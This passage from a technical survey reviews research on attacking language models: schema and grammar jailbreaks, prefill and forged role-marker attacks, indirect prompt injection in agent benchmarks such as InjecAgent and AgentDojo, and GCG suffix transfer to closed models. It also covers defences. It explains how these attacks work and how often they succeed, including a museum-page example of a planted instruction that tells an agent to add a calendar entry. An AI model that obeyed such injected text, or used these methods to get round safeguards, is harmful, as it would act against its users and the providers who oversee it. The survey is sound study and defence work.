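The paper reports that harmful answers rose by 26.9 percentage points on local models and by 45.4 points on models reached through an API. The API figure combines increases of about 60 points on the three models hosted by Fireworks AI, which include the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and about 24 points on OpenAI's two closed models.

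Answers judged harmful did not always contain a usable program. On Llama-3-8B, the grammar raised the share of harmful answers on one benchmark from 48.7% to 70.1%, but the share that worked as requested fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. The judge assessed the code without running it, so "worked" means that the code appeared to match the request. In a check of 100 answers, humans agreed with 87% of the judge's verdicts on harm and 85% of its verdicts on whether the code worked.

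GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often responded to the grammar with valid code that did nothing. This let them refuse while still following the grammar, which may partly explain their lower rates of harmful answers. But these replies tended to take the same form, and a slightly stricter grammar raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 55.5% to 70.3%.

A schema can also contain text, which gives an attacker more options than a plain grammar does. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, a paper for the 2026 CCS security conference, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on 13 models with five benchmarks: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SorryBench and StrongREJECT. The figures below are averages across the benchmarks for the stronger of their two attacks, on four flagship models of 2025. The guard in the last column is a safety classifier that reads the schema but not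 the prompt.

| Model | No guard | Guard on the schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7% | 93.1% |

These are among the highest success rates reported for any jailbreak of those models, but they don't show how much constrained decoding contributes on its own. The attack also disguises the request, and disguise alone can weaken refusal, as in the experiments with formal syntax. A useful control would give the model the same disguised material and leave its answer unconstrained. The paper also doesn't report how often the flagship models comply with plain requests, although it does for older models such as GPT-4o, which complied with 1.2% of those in AdvBench.

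In a small experiment in the same paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues tracked next-token probabilities in Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight model, as they added parts of an attack to a harmful request. Asking for JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal. Enforcing a harmful schema removed direct refusals, but harmless continuations remained likely until the researchers added further pressure. So excluding refusals alone doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, which fits the empty programs from GPT-5.

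The strongest guard in the paper's headline comparison used GPT-4o to read the prompt and the schema together. The attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% without a guard. Both rates are for attacks on GPT-4o itself, using only AdvBench. Llama Guard 3, also reading both the prompt and the schema, detected slightly more of the attacks (28.6% against 24.2%), which would put the success rate at about 71%. These results are weak evidence about purpose-built guards, since the researchers adapted general models or classifiers for both.

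The study left out Anthropic's models because the company's public API did not offer JSON schemas with constrained decoding at the time. The researchers told OpenAI and Google about the problem in early 2025. They cannot see what either company has since changed inside its systems, and the tests do not cover the flagship models of 2026.

### Fixes in the model

A developer can train a model to stay safe even when someone else has written part of its answer. This training matters most for open-weight models because its effects remain in the downloaded parameters, although a determined user can still remove them by further training or by editing the parameters.

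Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on examples of their own attacks. After 20 passes through the data, the attack that supplies the answer's opening succeeded on 1.9% of requests, down from 89.4%, and the attack that removes the markers no longer worked at all. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, fell from 6.28 to 6.02, which the researchers consider a serious loss. Two lighter defences lowered the score by about as much or more, and the supplied opening still worked on 63% and 90% of requests. But the test examples came from the same kinds of attack as the training examples, so the result does not show that the model would resist a new kind.

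Training a model to refuse in words does little good when a grammar restricts its output to code. When Zhang, Lu and Li trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way, the rate of harmful answers fell from 28.4% to 5.4% in ordinary use, but only from 83.1% to 77.4% under the Python grammar. They then trained the model to prefer a refusal when it could write one, and harmless, unrelated code when it could write only code. This reduced the rate under the grammar to 5.6%.

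The models could learn to behave safely in the new format, which is good evidence that missing training was a large part of the problem. After the training, an attacker who revised the grammar up to ten times for each request succeeded no more than 13% of the time on any of the three models tested. Average accuracy on harmless programming tasks, with one attempt per task, fell from 68.6% to 66.9% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 53.7% to 46.9% on Llama-3-8B, but rose slightly on the third model. All three models were small and all the grammars were for code, so nobody yet knows whether the training would carry over to JSON schemas.

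Another approach, called circuit breakers, trains the network to divert its internal state when it begins to represent harmful content. In principle, this should work however the answer began. Zhang, Li and colleagues used 50 requests to compare a circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B with the standard one. The success rate of their simpler schema attack fell from 84% to 32%, but combining it with a jailbreak in the prompt raised the rate back to 78%. The circuit-breaker version produced valid structured output about as often as the standard one.

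### Fixes in the interface

A provider can also withhold the control these attacks need, without changing the model. The simplest way is to reject any request that ends with an unfinished assistant message. This removes prefill completely, but honest developers lose a convenient way to steer the format of an answer. Structured output can replace many of those uses, but the provider then has to examine schemas, because a schema can prescribe the opening of an answer and, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out, much of what follows.

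A user can forge a role marker by typing its characters if the tokenizer converts them into the special token. The tokenizer should instead encode them as ordinary characters, so that the model reads the marker as text and people can still ask questions about chat templates. Deleting the marker would also stop the forgery but would garble those questions. MetaBreak's filtering results suggest that either measure would remove most of the benefit attackers get from exact markers. Neither affects text that merely sounds like another speaker, which Ye and colleagues found could be persuasive without any markers.

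False assistant messages sent through an API are harder to prevent, because applications often have good reasons to shorten or edit a conversation before resending it. A provider could store the model's earlier answers and treat any other assistant messages as the developer's text. That would protect the record of who wrote what, but it would make legitimate edits more awkward.

Schemas need the same scrutiny as prompts, since both reach the model. For the simpler attack, which left harmful text visible in the schema, a guard that read the schema cut the attack's average success rate on three models from 95.8% to 7.9%. The results for the stronger attack show that the guard has to judge the prompt and schema together, rather than the schema alone. It may also need earlier turns of the conversation. This takes more computation, and the guard must understand complicated schemas about as well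 as the model it protects.

Providers could also change the decoding rules so that a refusal is always allowed. In the film-review example, the model would keep its 0.95 probability of declining, and the application would have to handle a reply outside the schema. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a version in which no user's grammar can exclude certain safety tokens. Always allowing refusals would weaken the guarantee of schema-compliant replies that makes structured output attractive, but only for requests the model would refuse.

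A classifier that checks the finished output can block a harmful answer whether the attacker used a forged marker, a prefill or a schema. This check adds delay and expense and can raise false alarms, and some harmful answers closely resemble legitimate material from safety research. For a reasoning model, the check must also cover any reasoning that the user can see, because the FAR.AI study found detailed harmful content there even when the model refused in its final answer.

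## Experiments with instructions hidden in retrieved content

An indirect prompt injection requires no direct access to the model, unlike forging markers, prefilling an answer or supplying a schema. The attacker writes an instruction into a web page, email or file and waits for somebody else's agent to read it. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as programs that search the web, edit a calendar or send a message.

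### From a sentence on a page to an action

Suppose a user asks an agent when the local museum opens on Sunday. The model writes a call to a web-reading tool, and the application fetches the museum's page and adds it to the token sequence as a tool message. The page gives the opening hours, but it also contains an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to add the museum's summer concert to the user's calendar. The injection fails if the model only answers the user's question. If the model writes a call to the calendar tool, the application runs it and adds a concert the user never asked for.

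The experiments in this section mostly count an attack as successful when the agent carries out the hidden instruction, for example by adding a concert to the calendar. Merely mentioning the concert in its answer doesn't count. A program can check whether the calendar has a new entry, whereas in a jailbreak study a judge has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful.

Counting actions avoids much of the disagreement between judges, but it makes the attack success rate (ASR) depend on the agent's skill as well as its caution:

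ASR = (share of cases in which the agent follows the injected instruction) × (share of those cases in which it completes the action).

A clumsy agent can therefore have a low ASR because it tries to obey the attacker and fails.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the attacker instructions are meant to cause direct harm, such as moving money or unlocking a door, and 32 are meant to steal data. A data theft counts as successful only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker.

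InjecAgent covers only a small part of an agent's work. Each test starts after the agent has fetched the attacker's text and ends one or two steps later. The attacker's instruction also fills the whole review or message, whereas a real attacker would probably surround it with ordinary text.

In the original tests, an agent built on GPT-4 with a general prompt for using tools carried out 23.6% of the attacks. This rose to 47.0% with a fixed sentence added to make the model more likely to obey. Without that sentence, versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for tool use carried out 6.6% and 3.8% of the attacks. These rates exclude replies that the benchmark could not interpret.

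*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole tasks in a simulated office workspace, Slack messaging account, travel agency and bank. The agent has to work out which tools to call. The first version pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases. The researchers used a program to check the simulated accounts afterwards, rather than a language model as judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

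AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects from the attack. Targeted ASR is the share of those cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. An agent that ignored all tool output would have a targeted ASR of zero but very low utility.

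More capable models tended to be easier to attack in the 2024 tests. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they followed the injection. Testing an attack on a weak open-weight agent could therefore understate its danger to a stronger closed one.

Small details also affected the success rate. A generic attack on GPT-4o succeeded 45.8% of the time when it did not name the user, but only 23.2% of the time when it used the wrong name.

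The most effective defence in these tests restricted the agent's tools. Before reading any outside content, the agent chose the tools it would need, and the application withheld the rest. In the museum example, the agent would have only the web-reading tool and could not use the calendar. The defence cut the ASR on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, which was true of 17% of the cases, or when the agent cannot choose its tools in advance.

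Researchers still use AgentDojo in 2026. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairs of tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran the benchmark on 13 models from six providers.

### Plain text against forged role markers

For *ChatInject*, Chang and colleagues ran both benchmarks on six open-weight models, leaving out AgentDojo's office workspace. They compared two versions of each injection with the same wording, one in plain text and one with the target model's own role markers added.

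| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
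| Average | 15.13% | 45.90% | 5.18% | 32.05% |

GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss-120b almost never obeyed the plain injections, so a test with plain text alone would have made them look nearly immune. OpenAI's ranking of roles for gpt-oss places tool output last. The result is consistent with training on this ranking working well when the labels are right, and also being much of the reason forged labels work. However, the low plain-text ASR is weaker evidence that the training works than it looks, because any injection tended to send gpt-oss-120b into a series of tool calls that ended the task early, which would also lower the ASR.

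Llama-4-Maverick followed 79.4% of the forged messages on InjecAgent but only 17.2% on AgentDojo. It completed just 22.8% of AgentDojo's user tasks even without an attack, so some of its apparent resistance there is probably an inability to carry out the injected tasks.

The attacks also disrupted users' tasks. Averaged over the six models, the agents completed about 63% of them without an attack, 46% with a plain injection and 33% with forged markers.

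Chang and colleagues also tried hiding an invented conversation in the tool output, in which a user and an assistant gradually agree to the attacker's request. The attack succeeded 52.33% of the time on InjecAgent with forged role markers and about 8% without them. On AgentDojo, it averaged about 39% with markers and 20% without, so persuasion had some effect even without them. On Qwen3-235B, the unmarked conversation succeeded 60.9% of the time, more often than a single instruction with forged markers.

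To check the mechanism, the researchers measured how two models divided their attention between the user's instruction and the attacker's. Forged markers raised the attacker's share from 47% to 54% on Qwen3 and from 49% to 68% on gpt-oss. This fits the role-probe results of Ye and colleagues but does not prove that the shift in attention caused the agent to obey.

The researchers tried three common defences: warning the model about injections, marking off tool output with delimiters and repeating the user's request. Even with these defences, forged-marker attacks on the two models tested, Qwen3-235B and Grok-3, succeeded more often than plain injections did with no defence. Two separate detectors lowered the ASR but removed the entire tool output whenever they flagged something, so the agent often had too little information to finish the user's task.

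### Markers borrowed from open-weight models

An attacker usually can't see a closed model's template, so Chang and colleagues tested whether markers from one model would work on another. Among the six open-weight models, borrowed markers usually worked much less well than the target's own. The middle row below averages the paper's results for all the borrowed markers.

| Injected text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
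|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15% | 5% |
| Another model's markers | 11% | 9% |
| The target's own markers | 46% | 32% |

On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 obeyed 57% of injections that used its own markers and no more than 0.3% of those that used any other model's. These results rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any strange-looking text around an instruction makes a model more likely to obey it. An attack that depends on the exact format of its source model may therefore have little effect on other models.

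However, the three closed models were more vulnerable to borrowed markers than this suggests. The table shows results for Qwen3's markers, which had the highest average on these models.

| Closed model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, Qwen3 markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, Qwen3 markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 31.7% | 6.4% | 27.3% |
| Grok-3 | 2.3% | 29.8% | 8.2% | 33.2% |
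| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Average | 4.4% | 29.6% | 7.6% | 23.5% |

These figures are higher than an attacker should expect from an arbitrary choice of markers, because Qwen3's were the best of seven sets. The average success rate over all seven was about 16% on each benchmark, still well above plain text. An attacker could also have used open-weight models to narrow the choice. On those models, Qwen3's markers were the most effective borrowed set on InjecAgent, and Kimi-K2's were the most effective on AgentDojo. Kimi-K2's markers succeeded about 20% of the time against the closed models on both benchmarks.

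On AgentDojo, the attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 8.2% to 10.1%. That is a difference of about seven cases out of the 389 in the three simulations the study used, and it could easily be chance. Five of the other six sets of markers made the attack less successful than plain text. Yet Qwen3's markers also reduced the share of user tasks that Gemini completed from 76.9% to 64.3%, so the attack interfered with its work even though it rarely achieved the attacker's goal. The large rise on InjecAgent did not carry over to AgentDojo, the more realistic benchmark, which is a good reason not to describe any model as vulnerable or safe based on one benchmark.

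Chang and colleagues explain the differences by how similar two templates are. They joined each model's role markers into one string, ran it through a small open-weight model and averaged the activations from the last layer. They then measured the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair of templates. On each of the three open-weight targets they examined, markers more similar to the target's own tended to produce a higher ASR and lower utility. Attacks on Qwen3 succeeded 47.0% of the time with Kimi-K2's markers, which were the most similar to Qwen3's, and 19.2% of the time with Grok-2's, which were the least similar. When the researchers rewrote a model's own markers in lookalike characters, similarity fell sharply and the ASR returned to roughly the plain-text level.

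That is good evidence that resemblance matters, although it rests on a few templates and three target models, and the similarity scores come from smaller relatives of those models. The explanation is more speculative for closed models. Nobody outside the companies can measure how similar their templates are, so the paper infers similarity from the success of the attacks. The closed models may instead have learned to recognise popular open formats from their training data.

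The paper also suggests that markers transfer especially well within a company's family of models. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss's markers worked best on GPT-4o, Grok-2's worked best on Grok-3, and those of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 worked best on Gemini, though only by 0.2 percentage points. The pattern did not hold on InjecAgent, where none of these three pairings was the best match. Grok-3, for example, followed 50.9% of injections with Gemma's markers and 19.7% with Grok-2's.

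All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates themselves say little about current products.

### Training models to rank or separate sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's method for training models to rank messages by their source and test it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it agrees with higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it conflicts with them. For example, a user of a car-sales assistant may ask it to speak Spanish but may not turn it into a gardening assistant.

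The researchers generated two kinds of training example. To teach the model when to obey, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to produce the complete poem. To teach it when to ignore an instruction, they added a conflicting instruction and trained the model to answer as it would have without that instruction. For web browsing, they trained another model to write injections that confused the target. They treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore.

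Wallace and colleagues compared the result with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had received similar fine-tuning without these examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on attack types they had deliberately left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

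Ranking text by its label is useful only if the labels are correct. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, so software that assigns the wrong label creates a vulnerability. ChatInject exploits the same reliance on labels by making the model misread them.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) addresses forged labels. An application submits its instruction and data separately, and software in front of the model joins them with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the model to ignore any extra instruction in the data, using a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that contained such an instruction, sometimes preceded by a fake reply.

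The test used 208 tasks and an injection that told the model to print a particular word. In the TAP attack, shown in the table below, another language model writes and revises the injection. GCG, the suffix search from jailbreak research, appends its tokens to the injection in this test.

| Attack | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reply with the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
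| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ thus stopped the attack that most resembles ChatInject, and the general quality of the models' answers barely changed. It was much weaker against attacks that a program had tailored to each task. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace this weakness to the training objective. If x is an input with an injection and y⁺ is the answer to the legitimate instruction, StruQ minimises

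L = −log p(y⁺ | x).

This raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. SecAlign adds y⁻, the answer to the injected instruction, and trains the model to prefer y⁺. In direct preference optimization, the method it uses, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log[p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely, relative to p₀. Developers can generate these pairs automatically because they always know which instruction is legitimate.

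*May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that SecAlign also keeps StruQ's use of delimiters and a filter. In SecAlign's original tests on five models, hand-written injections never succeeded, and optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, under a quarter of their rate against StruQ.

### A stronger audit of StruQ and SecAlign

Those low rates rose when Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, gave the attacker information about the model's training that normally only its developer would have. They argue that a defence should withstand an unrealistically strong attacker, because nobody can predict which attacks will appear after release.

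With this extra information, the attack succeeded on up to 100% of tasks against StruQ and up to 96% against SecAlign, on small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Ordinary GCG reached only 6% on Llama-3-8B with SecAlign. Giving it as many search steps as the stronger attack raised its success rate only slightly, so the difference came mainly from the information, not the extra computing. Each rate comes from only 50 tasks, but the gap is far too large to be explained by chance.

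Real attackers may not have such access, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test using only model files that anyone could download, and still succeeded on 18 of 20 tasks. They also report that other researchers have since broken these defences with realistic attacks.

In most of these tests, the injected instruction was again to print one word. This is a sensitive test of whether the model follows an injected instruction, but it is easier for an attacker than making an agent complete several steps with tools. In a smaller test with more varied instructions, the stronger attack succeeded on 80% of 20 tasks against Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG. The results show that a near-zero ASR under a standard attack is poor evidence of safety, but they do not give a failure rate for closed models with similar training, because all the audited models were small and open-weight.

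Newer versions have had mixed results. Meta has released Llama models with an improved form of SecAlign, including a 70-billion-parameter model that Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe as more robust than existing commercial defences. The audit did not test that model. On the new 8-billion-parameter version, an injection developed on an older defended Llama succeeded 63.9% of the time without any changes, while injections developed on Mistral and Qwen never succeeded. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises a model more heavily for violating the most important ones. A finer ranking could help an agent choose between several legitimate sources, but the model would still have to identify which source an instruction came from.

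## Tests of transfer from open-weight to closed models

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues tested transfer only between open-weight models. The claim that attacks can also transfer to closed models dates to July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that text developed on small open-weight models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

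### Suffixes developed on Vicuna

GCG, the search program from the 2023 paper, looks for a suffix of mostly meaningless tokens to add to a request. The aim is to find the suffix s that minimises

L(s) = − Σₘ Σᵢ log pₘ(aᵢ | xᵢ, s).

Here xᵢ is a training request, aᵢ is an opening that agrees to it (for a bread recipe request, a sentence announcing the recipe), and pₘ is the probability that source model m gives to that opening. L falls as these openings become more likely. Summing over many requests and several models favours a suffix that works generally. The formula does not include the target model, so any success on it is a by-product of optimising against the source models.

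Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using 25 harmful requests and two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's answers. For a third suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests from AdvBench.

| Text sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
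| Request plus an instruction to begin agreeably | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes (ensemble) | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The single suffixes clearly transferred to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 but barely affected Claude 2, where the best of them succeeded on about seven of the 388 requests. Success rates on the closed models ranged from zero to about half, even though a suffix developed for Vicuna-7B alone worked on 98% of new requests to that model.

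The ensemble figures instead count a request as a success if any of up to four suffixes worked on it (the three above and a longer one that joined them). PaLM 2's answers varied from one attempt to the next, so the researchers sampled eight for each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. An ensemble attack on PaLM 2 could therefore have 32 chances to succeed on each request, compared with four on the other models.

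This paper gives different success rates in different places, so anyone citing it has to specify which figure they mean. Its overview of results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together, and its detailed results give the figures above. Two other results involved adapting the attack to the target model, so they are not examples of transfer in the strict sense. The researchers added a word game before the request to produce the published screenshots of Claude 2 complying, and one of them reached nearly 100% success on GPT-3.5 by rewording the failed requests by hand.

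Optimizing a suffix against more open-weight models, or for longer, did not reliably improve transfer to closed models. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. In one run, success on closed models rose through the first half of the search and then fell, while the suffix fitted its source models at least as well as before, so an attacker monitoring only those models would have missed the decline.

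### Replications on other models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested how far the 2023 result extends. Their paper is the journal version of a preprint with a blunter title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They developed suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 13 open-weight models. Their measure subtracts what a model does without the attack:

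ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it).

Six of the 13 models had received preference training for safety: two sizes each of Llama-2 and Gemma, and two versions of Starling. This training used either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization. On all six, the average ΔASR was close to zero, even though the test favored the attack, because Meade and colleagues evaluated the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to develop them. The other seven models had learned to refuse from example answers alone. Several were vulnerable, although at least one, OpenChat-3.5, was not. Two other automated attacks also transferred inconsistently.

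To check whether their replication had failed because they ran the attack incorrectly, Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with its own settings, 388 requests and phrase-matching judge. They got results similar to those of 2023 on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT-7B, three models without preference training, but no transfer on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The 2023 paper lists Llama-2-Chat among the affected models but, according to Meade and colleagues, gives no transfer rate for it. They conclude that the two papers disagree because they tested different models, and the partial reproduction supports this well.

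Developing suffixes on a better-defended model did not help either. Suffixes developed on the six preference-trained models sometimes failed on those same models. When Llama-2-13B-Chat was the source, the average ΔASR on that model was only 4.0 points. Suffixes that worked on either Llama-2-7B-Chat or Llama-2-13B-Chat did not reliably work on the other.

Meade and colleagues put their results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an appendix and chose not to draw conclusions from them. That caution is reasonable, because OpenAI might have patched the models against these suffixes without telling anyone, and outsiders don't know what filters or system messages surround them. But GPT-4 had also had preference training, and a single suffix still worked on about a third of requests in 2023, so preference training can't be the only factor that decides whether a suffix transfers. Zou and colleagues had suggested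 that suffixes found on Vicuna transferred unusually well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3-8B, a source model without that link. They developed suffixes on it with 20 requests and tested them on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, using HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. They also tried a looser objective that penalised the model less for departing from one exact opening. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

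| Model | Original objective | Looser objective |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (source) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4% | 50.3% |

With the original objective, the suffixes did poorly even on Vicuna, which the researchers class among the models with weaker defences. An attack that works on a well-defended model therefore does not necessarily work on a weaker one. The closed GPT-3.5 was also easier to attack than the source model. The largest differences in the table have little to do with whether a model's weights are public, since Llama-2, Gemma and GPT-4 resisted the attacks and the other models mostly did not.

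With the original objective, the success rate on the source model had a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs, almost as large as the mean, so a single run was unreliable. The looser objective's results on the source varied far less between runs, and it raised the average success rate on the target models to 50.3%, but most of that gain came from models that were already vulnerable. On GPT-4 the rate rose only from 5.8% to 13.5%, or from 6.7% to 16.7% with Llama-2-7B as the source. The average across targets is therefore a poor guide to transfer to GPT-4, the most important target here.

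### Injections developed on Qwen3-4B

The newest detailed transfer test concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in June 2026 by three researchers at ETH Zurich, adapted GCG to the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates offices, banks and travel agencies. The attacker's goal stays in plain language, and GCG searches for tokens to put around it.

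The researchers developed two kinds of injection on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. A single-task injection is for an attacker who knows the environment and what the user will ask, such as a request to summarize a particular invoice. A universal injection has to work for many requests, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. The researchers then ran the injections on seven other models without changing them.

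| Target | Relation to source | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | The source itself | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same family | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Same family | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Same family | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | under 2% | under 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | under 2% | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | under 2% | under 2% |

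The success rates on the source model, Qwen3-4B, are high because the researchers used 20 pairs of user task and attacker's goal for which the search had already found an injection that worked on that model at least some of the time. Over the full set of 80 pairs, the same methods succeeded only 23.0% and 24.1% of the time, so 61.3% is not Qwen3-4B's general failure rate. Selecting pairs this way makes sense because an injection that fails on its source has nothing to transfer. It also makes the closed-model results more striking, since even injections known to work on the source almost never worked on three of the four closed models.

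Size alone doesn't explain the drop. Qwen3-235B has nearly sixty times as many parameters as the source model and still followed between a quarter and a third of the injections, while GPT-5-mini followed almost none. Universal injections transferred to Qwen3-32B better than single-task ones, keeping about three quarters of their success rate compared with two fifths. That fits the reason for summing over many requests, which is that a more general attack depends less on the details of its source model.

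The results within the Qwen family may overstate how much the added tokens contributed. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker's goal written as a plain instruction already succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, though almost never in the other two settings. The transfer figures don't subtract this kind of baseline, so some of the success on the larger Qwen models could come from the instruction alone. On closed models, success rates were near zero, so the tokens added little success whatever the baseline was.

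The GPT-5 agent had weaknesses that the work on Qwen3-4B did not find, so those near-zero rates do not show that it was immune. When the researchers had GPT-5 write injections and revise them based on the agent's responses, the success rate rose to between 4.5% and 4.7%. The universal version succeeded at least once in four independent attempts on 30% of the task pairs. On Qwen, random changes worked about as well as gradient-guided search, which suggests that access to the model's parameters helped this kind of attacker less than one might expect.

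All four closed models date from 2025, and the study used only one source model. According to the study, developing an injection on several models at once could improve transfer, and the gap may narrow as open-weight models get closer to the closed ones. As independent support, the study cites a large public competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in which 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen failed on every closed model.

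On the same benchmark, Chang and colleagues had more success with role markers borrowed from open-weight models, although they used different closed models and tasks. Many developers use role markers in some form, whereas a GCG suffix is fitted to the weights of particular models.

### Fixed formats tried across vendors

Some attacks are not derived from any one model's parameters. A person puts a request into a fixed template and sends the same text to every model. In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer announced an attack of this kind, which combined role-play with text made to resemble a policy file. In *Universal Bypass Discovery*, the company's own account, Sestito (2025) calls it the first single technique to get past the safeguards of nearly all major frontier models since developers began training models to rank instructions by source. Sestito lists open-weight and closed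 models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Mistral.

If one piece of text did all that, it would be a much stronger case of transfer than any suffix. But Sestito doesn't say how many requests the company tried on each model, how often they succeeded, who judged the answers or which models resisted. A model could be on the list after one success in fifty attempts. Sestito also moves from claiming success on "nearly all" models to claiming that the attack works against "any underlying model", and ends by recommending HiddenLayer's monitoring product. A commercial motive doesn't make the claim false, and the breadth of the list makes it likely that something transferred, but the post doesn't measure how reliably it did.

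Press coverage added no evidence. Tangermann's article for the news site Futurism, *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, repeated the announcement without an independent test, and its headline changed "nearly every" to "every".

A much better measurement of a fixed format appeared in 2026, when an independent researcher sent ClearHarm's 179 requests to 23 models from seven providers, first plainly and then inside one reusable template. The researcher has withheld the template, which combines several techniques that were already public. A Claude model graded the answers with StrongREJECT's rubric, and only a perfect score counted as a success. The researcher tested most models twice, once with reasoning off or minimal and once with it set high. Selected results follow.

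| Model | Access | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
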